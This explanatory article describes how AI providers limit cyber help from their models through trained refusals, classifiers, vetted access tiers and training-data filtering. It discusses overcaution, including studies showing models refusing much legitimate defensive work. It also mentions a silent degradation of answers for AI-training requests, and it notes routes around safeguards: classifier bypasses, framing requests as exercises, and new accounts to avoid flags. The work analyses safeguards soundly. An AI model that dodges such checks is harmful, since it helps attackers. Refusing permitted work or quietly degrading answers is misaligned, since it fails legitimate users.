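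Even with a precise definition, a classifier that reads the request has to estimate the difficulty before anyone knows the answer. A request to check a file for memory errors looks the same whether the file contains a beginner's mistake, a flaw that experts have missed for twenty years, or no flaw at all. Irregular's difficulty ratings for FrontierCyber showed that specialists struggle with such predictions too. A classifier that reads the answer can use the description of the flaw, but it still has to estimate whether other models would have found it, and flaws tend to look obvious once explained.

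Passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8 largely avoids this problem. Nobody has to estimate how hard a flaw is to find, because any flaw Opus 4.8 finds can be found with a widely available model. Anthropic notifies users when Fable blocks a request, which matters because finding no flaws is less reassuring when the weaker model did the search.

Anthropic appears to have stopped using difficulty to decide which searches of source code to allow. The summary of the Fable 5.1 system card allows everyone to search source code for flaws and makes no exception for difficult ones. This rule is much easier for classifiers to apply, but it also lets the public look for the kind of flaw that Anthropic had wanted to withhold two months earlier. Large customers can also use Claude Security, which uses Mythos to scan a company's code and suggests patches for people to review.

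### OpenAI's line for GPT-6 Astra

What OpenAI permits depends more on what the user wants to do with a flaw than on how hard the flaw is to find. The company recommends its general-purpose models for vulnerability discovery, code review and patch validation. But according to *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026), the standard release of Astra refuses more advanced tasks, including creating proof-of-concept exploits.

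This refusal covers much more than the harm that worries OpenAI most. OpenAI says Astra's safeguards must stop malicious users from attacking hardened systems in the ways that define the Critical level, but the refusal also covers a proof of concept for an old flaw in a hobbyist's program, which would not enable such an attack. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and planned to give defenders wider access through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

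Even if neither has applied to that programme, two people can make the same dual-use request and get different answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained Astra to adopt a more conservative refusal boundary (the line between requests it answers and requests it declines) for users flagged as potentially high risk.

OpenAI's rule is easier to apply than one based on how hard a flaw is to find, because an exploit is easier to recognise than an unusually elusive flaw. But OpenAI's rule also lets the public use a very strong model to look for such flaws.

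### One invented flaw under both sets of rules

Suppose thousands of programs use a small open-source library to open picture files. Each file begins with the picture's width and height. The library multiplies them to work out how much memory to reserve, at one byte per pixel, but stores the result as a 32-bit number, which cannot exceed 4,294,967,295.

A picture of 65,536 by 65,537 pixels needs 4,295,032,832 bytes. The stored number wraps around, like a car's odometer, so the library reserves only 65,536 bytes. When it loads the picture, it writes past the end of that space and overwrites whatever the program keeps next to it.

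The table follows the flaw from the first scan to a weaponised exploit, meaning one ready for use against real victims. It shows how the published rules apply to each step, but the actual safeguards could mistakenly block permitted work or allow prohibited work.

| Step | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra, standard release |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the source code for memory errors | Allows | Allows |
| Explain the error and how serious it is | Probably allows | Probably allows |
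| Make a picture file that crashes the library | Unclear, may block | Unclear, refuses if the file counts as a proof-of-concept exploit |
| Write a patch | Allows | Allows |
| Check that the patch works | Probably allows, but may block the crashing file | Allows, but may refuse to make the crashing file |
| Turn the crash into control of the program | Blocks as high-risk dual use | Refuses |
| Get past the protections of a browser or operating system | Blocks as high-risk dual use | Refuses |
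| Add ransomware, hide it from antivirus software and send it to victims | Blocks as prohibited use | Refuses |

The hardest case is a file that crashes a program by corrupting its memory. Epoch AI treats finding such an input as exploit development, but a maintainer might consider it an essential part of a good bug report. The file can also do damage without giving an attacker control of the program. If a website uses the library to process visitors' uploaded pictures, the file might take the site offline, and Anthropic prohibits help with denial-of-service attacks.

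But confirming the flaw may require that file. The model could be wrong, because another part of the library might reject such large pictures before the multiplication. Until somebody makes the file and sees the library fail, the maintainer has only an unconfirmed report. A public model that finds flaws but refuses to confirm them adds to the backlog of unchecked reports that Project Glasswing had already exposed.

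The effect of a refusal depends on the flaw. Here, a competent programmer who has read the model's explanation can make the file by changing two numbers, so a refusal delays attackers and defenders by only a few minutes. Other flaws appear only after a long and precise series of events, and reproducing one can take days. A refusal then considerably slows down both attackers and the volunteer who maintains the software. Anthropic lets individual maintainers apply for a tier that permits validation.

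Testing the patch raises the same problem. A careful maintainer keeps the crashing file and runs it against every new version to check that the flaw has not returned. This is an ordinary software test, but the file is also a proof of concept. OpenAI recommends its general models for patch validation, which is hard to reconcile with a strict refusal to write proofs of concept. If a provider accepted the risk to sites like the one above, it could allow files that only cause a crash and refuse those that give an attacker control.

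The patch also reveals the flaw. If the maintainer adds one line that rejects any picture whose width times height exceeds the limit, attackers can see from that line what the old version failed to check. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build exploits from patches and public vulnerability reports, and gives this as a reason for blocking automatic exploit generation.

Neither company could reasonably refuse to write or explain patches, so both have to refuse the attacker's next step, which is turning a patch into an exploit. Much depends on that refusal, because Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, where every task includes the patch. OpenAI ran that test with Daybreak Blue's permissions.

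The companies' general rules agree on the last three steps, but Anthropic can make exceptions for vetted users on some of those steps. An approved red team can get help writing the exploit, but no tier permits using it for extortion.

### Cryptanalysis

Cryptanalysis is the search for ways to break encryption and digital signatures. A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method affects every program that uses the method, even those that use it correctly. The owners of those programs have to replace the method, which can take years, whereas one line of code can repair a mistake in a picture library. An explanation of the mathematical weakness may also already contain most of the attack.

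In July, Anthropic classified research on cryptographic protocols as low-risk dual use, but its list had no separate entry for attacks on the underlying mathematics. On 28 July it announced two such attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its researchers used Mythos Preview to find them.

One attack is on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for standardization by NIST, the US standards agency. The research took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits would reduce the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴.

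The other attack is on a weakened form of AES-128, a widely used encryption method. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and the model sped up an existing attack on a seven-round version. Neither attack affected any system in use.

Anthropic could publish the HAWK attack safely because nobody yet depended on the scheme, and its designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported. Anyone can also easily check the result by running the code against a weaker version of HAWK and seeing whether it recovers the keys, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). Experts have to examine a subtler speed-up like the one for AES much more closely. Willison (2026) quotes Green's view that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis, because the world is moving to new algorithms and needs to know which ones it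 can trust.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public.

This time Anthropic and OpenAI reported the findings to the US government, then restricted access to them and did not publish their methods. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Outside researchers may still be allowed to use the models to test new candidates like HAWK, which are not yet widely used. The companies have not said which requests they will refuse or whether vetted cryptographers will be exempt.

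The companies defend their own research by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate work will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument also applies to the work of academic cryptographers, whose requests the new safeguards could block.

Safeguards on two companies' models can only delay the threat because, as the companies note in their statement, American labs are not the only ones doing research. The lasting remedy is to replace the vulnerable cryptography. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that both companies had expected to need several more years to do this in their own systems, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

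## How models are trained to refuse or comply

Some refusals come from classifiers, which work outside the model. Others come from the model itself, which has learned in training to decline.

A language model is first trained to predict text from a large collection of documents, and at that stage it isn't yet trained to refuse requests. The provider then trains its behavior, often with reinforcement learning. The model answers many requests, a grader scores the answers against the provider's rules, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the model gets high scores for refusing to write ransomware and for explaining a patch, it learns a refusal boundary somewhere between the two, which it also applies to requests it didn't see in training. OpenAI began safety training specifically for cyber requests with GPT-5.2 and added further safeguards in GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4.

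Better training can make models more accurate about which requests to refuse. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than earlier models across many subjects and refuses fewer harmless ones. In security work, however, a red team and a criminal can send exactly the same request, so a provider that wants to serve one and refuse the other needs different limits for different users.

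### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share one underlying model, as the current 5.2 versions do, and classifiers impose Fable 5's extra limits. When Fable blocks a request, Opus 4.8 takes over, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete such requests. Mythos answers them for approved cyber defenders. According to Anthropic, more than 95% of early Fable sessions involved no handover to Opus 4.8, and in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos.

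This arrangement lets Anthropic lift safeguards one subject at a time. Project Glasswing's partners received the model without its cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned to give some biomedical researchers a version with the cyber safeguards but without those for biology and chemistry. Anthropic can also change the limits without retraining the main model, as it did in July when it added a classifier after the Amazon researchers' bypass. Some safety tests also carry over between models. Anthropic assessed how often Mythos 5 misbehaved and expected a similar result for Fable 5.

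The drawback of relying on classifiers is that the public model keeps all of its cyber ability. In Anthropic's cyber tests, Fable 5 made no progress on the tasks while its classifiers were blocking responses, but nobody in those tests tried to evade the classifiers. An attacker who gets a request past them reaches a model as capable as Mythos, limited only by the refusals it learned in training.

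### Copies trained to refuse less

OpenAI builds separate models for its most trusted users. It fine-tunes a copy of a finished general-purpose model, which means training the copy further on a narrower set of examples. It has done this with four generations of models in 2026.

| Model | Announced | Built on | Purpose of the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | 14 April | GPT-5.4 | Fewer refusals, and new abilities such as reverse engineering compiled programs |
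| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 7 May | GPT-5.5 | Mainly fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 10 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fewer refusals, and more skill at finding zero-days and chaining exploits |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | GPT-6 Astra | More skill at finding and validating exploitable flaws, and staying within the authorised scope |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses at three levels of access, using a published flaw in React Server Components, software for building websites. When a user asks for a proof-of-concept exploit, the standard GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. GPT-5.5 with verified access writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to practise on, but declines when the user asks to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber also writes the code for use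 on a live website, and checks it against the practice server.

A request to attack a live site doesn't prove that the user owns it, so a more permissive model depends heavily on checks outside it, including vetting users.

Separate models cost more to maintain, because each needs its own training and safety evaluation. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6-Cyber separately from Sol and placed both at "High", one level below Critical. But separation also makes it easier to restrict access. According to *Daybreak Red*, an OpenAI page for developers, the company's specialised cyber models require separate approval, and OpenAI has to set them up for each customer. A different model answers members of the public, so they cannot reach a specialised one by fooling a classifier and would need an approved user's account.

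The purpose of the extra training has also shifted from making models more permissive towards making them more skilled. OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. By November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* was calling the newest model "a major leap in security research". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and developed working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 with the same research tools.

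That comparison combines the effects of specialised training and a newer base model, which the ExploitGym scores help to separate. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1%, the general-purpose Astra 42.4% and GPT-6 Cyber 48.5%. If OpenAI ran the test the same way each time, Astra already had about 10 of the 16 points gained between the two specialised models. A company that stopped making specialised cyber models would still produce models that are better at writing exploits.

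### What the completion rates measure

OpenAI created a test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate to find out how much less its new model refused. The test measures how often a model responds to requests for things like exploit chains, login bypasses, and privilege escalation. OpenAI published four results in August.

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public, with classifiers | 1.5% |
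| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue, with classifiers removed | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing Sol's classifiers raised the share of the most offensive requests that Sol answered by only half a percentage point. Replacing Sol with a copy trained to refuse less raised that share by another 93 points. Sol's trained refusals were therefore enough to stop nearly all of these requests.

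The classifiers alone might also have been enough. Removing them while another safeguard remains doesn't show whether they would have been. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the same requests on GPT-5.6-Cyber with Sol's public classifiers, and the published results don't include that test. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 indicate that classifiers can block this sort of work when nobody tries to evade them.

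One of OpenAI's sample requests asks for a tool that gets past the prompts protecting passwords on a Mac and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. A red team might use this tool to find out what an intruder could take from an employee's laptop, but a thief could use it to steal that data. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, although OpenAI had trained it mainly to be permissive and offered it only to vetted users. Overall, it complied with 57.3% of the requests in the test, and security researchers had complained about how often it refused.

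Daybreak Blue is meant to stop classifiers from interrupting work such as incident response and vulnerability management. This test leaves out that work and covers only requests that Blue was never meant to unlock, so the low completion rate does not show that the tier is useless. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* notes that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates on several companies' models. The test does not measure how much Blue reduced those refusals.

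A completion rate measures how often a model complies, so a model could score 95% while writing mediocre exploits. The rate also does not measure safety, because GPT-5.6-Cyber would presumably comply just as often for someone who had stolen an approved user's account.

GPT-5.6-Cyber had mixed results in OpenAI's tests of skill. It beat Sol on ExploitGym and on an internal test of finding new flaws and judging their severity. It did worse at an open-ended task of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. A maintainer who needs a clear bug report may therefore be better off with Sol, even though it refuses more. On ExploitBench with the standard limit of 300 turns, Sol performed best and used fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes), but the gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit. The Next Web concludes that the specialised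 model is better at the narrow offensive task but not at every part of the surrounding work.

OpenAI ran Sol on ExploitBench with Daybreak Blue access, the same access with which Sol completed only 2.0% of the advanced requests. Yet on ExploitBench, Sol turned browser flaws into full exploits, and did it better than the specialised model. Perhaps Sol is more likely to treat a self-contained exercise with a known flaw as legitimate than a request for an attack tool. If so, Sol learned to refuse requests based partly on their apparent purpose, which the person writing the request controls.

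### A boundary that moves with the user

OpenAI can make GPT-6 Astra refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk without moving them to another model. One way to train this behavior is to attach a hidden note about the user to the conversation, then reward different answers to the same request depending on the note. The model learns both refusal boundaries, and the provider uses the note to choose which one applies.

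Similarly, OpenAI has Astra apply stricter rules on subjects such as dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods when a user is known or predicted to be under 18.

For cyber requests, the value of this method depends on how well OpenAI identifies risky users. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 people make a request and 100 of them are malicious. If OpenAI flags 80 of the malicious people and 2% of the honest ones, 9,702 honest and 20 malicious people remain unflagged. As before, an answer used honestly counts as a gain of 1, and the harm from misuse depends on the request.

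| Harm from one misuse | Answer everyone | Answer only unflagged users |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (a patch) | +9,000 | +9,522 |
| 99 (a moderately risky request) | 0 | +7,722 |
| 999 (a working exploit) | −90,000 | −10,278 |

The flag matters most in the middle row, where it makes a request clearly worth answering when it wasn't before. It cannot justify giving exploits to everyone without a flag, because 20 undetected attackers are still too many. It also helps little with patches, which were already worth answering. In all three rows, 198 honest people get refusals they do not deserve, and some of them will be security researchers whose ordinary work looks suspicious.

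Nobody would want to forge a flag that only tightens the limits, whereas an attacker would go to some trouble to forge one that loosened them. Attackers can still avoid being flagged by opening a new account or behaving harmlessly until they need the model, so the flag works better against people who keep using one identity.

### Taking the ability away

All of these methods leave the model able to do what it refuses to do. A provider could instead try to make the model worse at hacking. Anthropic tried this while training Claude Opus 4.7, which it released in April 2026, shortly after announcing Project Glasswing. ITPro quotes the company as saying it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning cyber abilities in particular.

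ITPro takes this statement as a sign that Anthropic actively toned the model down. The statement is weaker than that, since a company can experiment with a reduction without achieving much of one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the model's safety document, reports that Opus 4.7 is more capable than Opus 4.6 in general but similar in cyber ability. Either a successful reduction or ordinary training that happened not to improve the model's hacking would produce that pattern. Telling them apart would require a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction.

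Anthropic did not rely on the experiment. It gave Opus 4.7 safeguards that detect and block prohibited and high-risk cyber requests, and two months later it released Fable 5 with the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5. A company that sells hacking capabilities to approved defenders has a reason to keep them in its public model, because removing them would mean training and maintaining two models.

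Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had a different problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to publish the model's weights. Users could then run the model without classifiers and train away its refusals, much as OpenAI does when it makes a Cyber model. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, rarely refused. The Decoder reports that it helped with exploit development and offensive operations without objecting when British and American government institutes tested it.

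Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the new model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as training continued. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning exercises. Mid-training is a stage between the first broad training and the later training on behaviour and tasks. Moonshot removed the security material from both the data and the exercises, and kept the general coding work.

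It then tested the effect using recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to run code of its choice with the software's protections switched on. A version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0% for the released version.

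Maier rightly values this as a rare comparison of a model with and without the data, and calls the effect more modest than Moonshot's framing suggests. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can make more attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the released model would succeed about 43% of the time, and five attempts would take it past the other model's 90.5% success rate. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the model might never solve some of them, so an attacker would probably need more than two extra attempts.

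Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the older Kimi K3's score as 33%. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.5 points over Kimi K3 if Moonshot had not filtered out security material. The filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, so most of the improvement remained. Either the remaining improvement came from general training in coding and reasoning, or Moonshot's filters missed a lot of security material.

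Moonshot defends the release by arguing that open weights should not extend the frontier of cyber ability, and that proprietary models released at least three months earlier are still ahead of K3.1 Pro. But the public versions of those models have safeguards, while K3.1 Pro's users can remove any that it has. An attacker whom Fable or Astra refuses may therefore gain a great deal from a somewhat weaker model that complies. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as those who audit old code that rarely gets a security review.

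### Why the harmful part is hard to remove

Removing security material from a model's training data has a limited effect because the knowledge needed to find flaws also appears in programming textbooks, bug trackers and code comments. In the invented picture library, a model has to know how a stored number can wrap around and how a program can overwrite its own memory, whether it is looking for the flaw or helping the maintainer write the patch. A filter that removed all of this knowledge would produce a model that writes insecure programs.

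Some knowledge is more useful to attackers, such as how to arrange a program's memory so that the overwritten part gives control of the machine. A filter can target write-ups of these techniques, but a strong model may be able to work out the techniques from how processors and operating systems manage memory, which any good coding assistant has to understand. Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits to general progress, which supports this possibility.

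Unlearning is an alternative to filtering. The provider trains the finished model further so that it performs badly on chosen subjects, which costs much less than retraining it without the data. The provider has the same difficulty choosing the subjects as with filtering, and unlearning may suppress the knowledge without erasing it, in which case a little more training could bring it back. Filtering keeps the material out of training altogether, but K3.1 Pro got only part of that benefit because Moonshot filtered only the later stages. Maier infers that the model shares its base with Kimi K3, which could already exploit a third of the flaws in the test.

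The comparison Maier reports also covers only exploit development. To judge whether the removal favoured defenders, Moonshot would need to test both versions on finding flaws, writing patches and analysing malware. If those scores also fell by 9.5 points, the removal would have hurt defenders as much as attackers.

Even a perfect filter on the training data would not permanently keep the knowledge from the model. Someone using K3.1 Pro can paste in a description of an attack technique or let the model search the web for one. With the weights and enough computing power, they can also train it on the removed material, much of which is public because defenders need it too.

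## How classifiers screen requests and answers

Unlike a trained refusal, a classifier can stop an answer that the model itself was willing to give.

Anthropic has explained its method most fully for the classifiers that guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes that system. Fable 5's classifiers, including those for cybersecurity, build on the company's earlier classifier work.

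### From a request to a block

The classifier first reads the request alone. If the request passes, the model starts writing its answer, and the classifier reads the answer in small batches together with the request. An earlier Anthropic design used one classifier for requests and another for answers, and the answer classifier did not receive the request. In the invented picture library, the answer "65,536 by 65,537" looks harmless unless it is read with the user's request for a picture size that crashes the program.

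Each check produces a score. The cheapest kind of classifier, a linear probe, gets its score from numbers that the main model has already computed. As a language model processes each token, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

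The x's are the activations, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. During training, Anthropic averages the total over a run of neighbouring tokens, so that one alarming word does not cause a whole answer to be classified as harmful.

The system blocks a request or answer if the classifier scores it above a chosen threshold. Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds based on how many refusals they could accept. For one system, they set the threshold so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A lower threshold would have caught more harmful requests, but also more legitimate ones.

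Running a capable classifier on every conversation takes a lot of computation. Anthropic's first system, from 2025, added about 23% to the computation required, so the company now uses two stages. In one version, a small classifier read everything and passed about 10% of the traffic to a second classifier roughly three times its size. The first stage can raise many false alarms because a flag only sends the conversation to the second classifier for a closer look. The two stages used less than half the computation of running the larger classifier on everything.

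In the final version, a probe does the first screening, and the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a similar arrangement for Claude Opus 5, in which a probe reads the activations on every request and passes anything it flags to a second check.

### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI also screens conversations with GPT-6 Astra in two steps. A fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns cybersecurity, or biology and chemistry. It does not have to judge whether the content is dangerous, so ordinary security work is supposed to trigger it.

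OpenAI sends flagged content to a language model it calls a safety reasoner, which is trained to identify which threat category, if any, an answer belongs to. The system blocks answers in the high-risk categories. For users without trusted access, it also restricts some dual-use work, such as large-scale vulnerability research by AI agents and developing exploits that chain several flaws.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor Astra's activations as it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output, and a separate check decides whether to resume or block it. An honest user who triggers a false alarm may notice only a short delay. The same activation pattern can mean different things in different models, so OpenAI has to retrain the classifiers for each model.

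OpenAI tests the whole system on deliberately difficult cases, including borderline conversations from real use. These tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but they do not measure how often the system blocks ordinary defenders.

### Handing requests to a weaker model

In April 2026, when Anthropic's new cyber safeguards blocked a request, the user got an error message instead of an answer. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) reproduces the message from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The message linked to a form for security professionals who wanted fewer restrictions, and suggested switching to Claude Sonnet 4, a much older model, if the refusals continued.

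Fable 5 made switching models automatic. When a safeguard fires, Opus 4.8 takes over and the user gets a notice. Anthropic calls this "a far better experience than an outright refusal". That is probably true for routine work, since Opus 4.8 can explain a memory error or write a patch, but less so for a flaw that only the stronger Fable 5 would find. Willison reports that developers who build their own products on Fable can see through Anthropic's programming interface when a safeguard has fired, and can choose whether another model takes over automatically.

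A notice also helps attackers by showing them which requests the filter stops. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic at first silently gave worse answers to people who asked Fable 5 for help with training advanced language models. It backed down after an angry reaction and began openly passing their requests to Opus 4.8.

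### The share of traffic affected

The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of early Fable 5 sessions, each of which can contain many requests. That figure includes correct blocks, as The Hacker News (2026) points out. It also covers biology, chemistry and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. It therefore differs from a false-positive rate, which is the share of honest requests that a filter blocks, though a practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US took it to mean a false-positive rate of roughly 5%.

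The share of individual requests that are wrongly blocked could be much lower than 5%. If a filter wrongly blocked one legitimate request in 1,000, independently each time, a session of 50 such requests would have a 4.9% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.999⁵⁰).

The rate could also be much higher for security professionals. If only 4% of sessions involved security, the filter could interrupt every one of them and the average could still be below 5%. *Claude Fable 5*, a blog post by the security-testing firm CovertSwarm, argues that the interrupted 5% is the work security professionals do.

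Classifiers can block a larger share of queries in some subjects, such as chemistry, than they do overall. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers refused 0.38% of all production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in conversations almost certainly about chemistry, classifiers blocked an additional 3.4% of the queries that the model itself had not refused, about nine times the overall rate.

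Pogorelec reports that the current model, Fable 5.2, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests across all subjects. Defenders would want to know what share of security work it still hands over, which a relative fall does not measure.

### The safety margin

Classifiers are meant to score harmful requests higher than honest ones, but the scores overlap, so no threshold separates the two perfectly. Anthropic creates a safety margin by setting the threshold so low that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

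The margin also provides some protection against minor bypasses, because someone who gets just past the threshold usually reaches content in the margin, which is unlikely to be harmful.

A provider can shrink the margin as its classifiers improve or it learns more about the risk. Anthropic has done this for biology, where Fable 5's updated classifier triggers on many fewer harmless requests than the launch version did.

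A wide margin is a problem because honest requests greatly outnumber harmful ones. The table uses invented numbers to compare two filters for a provider that receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| | Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 5% | Catches 99.9%, wrongly blocks 15% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 990 | 999 | +9 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 1 | −9 |
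| Honest requests blocked | 49,950 | 149,850 | +99,900 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1.9% | 0.7% | −1.3 points |

The first filter sounds accurate, yet only about 2% of its blocks are correct. Statisticians call this share the filter's precision:

precision = (p × t) / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of requests that are harmful, t is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and f is the share of honest requests that it blocks. When p is 0.1%, even catching every harmful request would barely raise the share of blocks that are correct, because almost all blocks fall on the 99.9% of requests that are honest. For half of its blocks to be correct, the first filter would have to cut f from 5% to about 0.1%.

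A filter with low precision can still be worth using. The first filter blocks about 50 honest requests for each harmful one it stops, which is justified if the harmful one would have produced a working exploit. The stricter filter blocks another 11,100 honest requests for each additional harmful one it stops. If refusing an honest user does 1 unit of harm, as in the earlier examples, blocking the nine additional harmful requests is worthwhile only if each block prevents more than 11,100 units of harm.

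Whether the stricter filter is justified depends on how much harm a missed request could do in the worst case. The filter reduces missed requests from ten to one, and a single exploit for a popular browser could affect millions of people. But many of the requests in a classifier's margin are for much less dangerous work, such as checking old code for common mistakes.

Passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8 reduces how much honest users lose from a wide margin. If this weaker model provides 80% of Fable's value, an honest user loses 0.2 units of value from a mistaken block instead of 1, and the break-even harm falls from 11,100 to 2,220. This assumes that Opus 4.8 gives attackers nothing useful, which is roughly true for difficult exploits but not for simple tasks.

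If about 98% of blocks are mistakes, a better classifier can remove more than half of all blocks without unblocking any harmful requests. This is how Fable 5.2 could block far fewer requests without becoming easier to misuse.

### Evidence of false positives

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards were stricter than ideal, and OpenAI acknowledges that its automated systems may flag some valuable defensive work. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to identify false positives, so business customers give up some privacy in part to help improve the filter.

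Practitioners describe cases in which classifiers mistakenly flagged legitimate work. Helton had asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in new settings for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when, for example, a programmer saves a change to a project. Red teams and attackers also look for ways to abuse such scripts, so this was a borderline case. The practitioner in SecurityBrief US found that requests containing terms central to routine defence, such as "CVE", the label for entries in the public register of flaws, often went to Opus 4.8. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* reports similar complaints that simple code analysis triggered Fable 5's filters, which critics described as keyword-based.

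These accounts show which kinds of work run into trouble, but not how often, because few people write about a request that went through.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how often models refuse legitimate requests. It uses 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems from professional attackers, so all of the requests were legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague or evasive answers as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, 6.6%.

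The models were least helpful with some of the most important tasks. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. They refused requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as requests without them.

Campbell and colleagues then tested whether such words alone explained the refusals. They trained simple statistical models to predict which requests the language models would refuse, and scored the predictions from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). A predictor given only whether a request contained offensive terms or a claim of authorisation scored 0.57, while one given a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.83. The language models were apparently responding to a general resemblance to harmful requests, which is harder to fix than reliance on a list of forbidden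 words.

The study measured refusals that older models learned in training, not the behavior of classifiers, so its percentages are weak evidence about Fable or Astra. Classifiers probably also flag some legitimate security work, because they too learn from examples of harmful requests, and legitimate work resembles those examples.

OpenAI's figures for Astra are more current. They compare standard access with Daybreak Blue on tasks that defenders need.

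| Share of tasks completed | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Blue access, both models also completed all the tasks in vulnerability discovery, analysis and patching. Blue makes a very large difference on the work it is meant to unlock. It appeared to change very little in the August test, which used more offensive requests, and Astra with Blue still completes only 3.5% of those.

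It also suggests that, if Blue again worked by removing Sol's classifiers, the classifiers were stopping most proof-of-concept requests and Sol's trained refusals were stopping the more offensive ones.

OpenAI would not count the refused proofs of concept as errors, although a maintainer may need one to confirm a flaw.

### Why a filter cannot see permission

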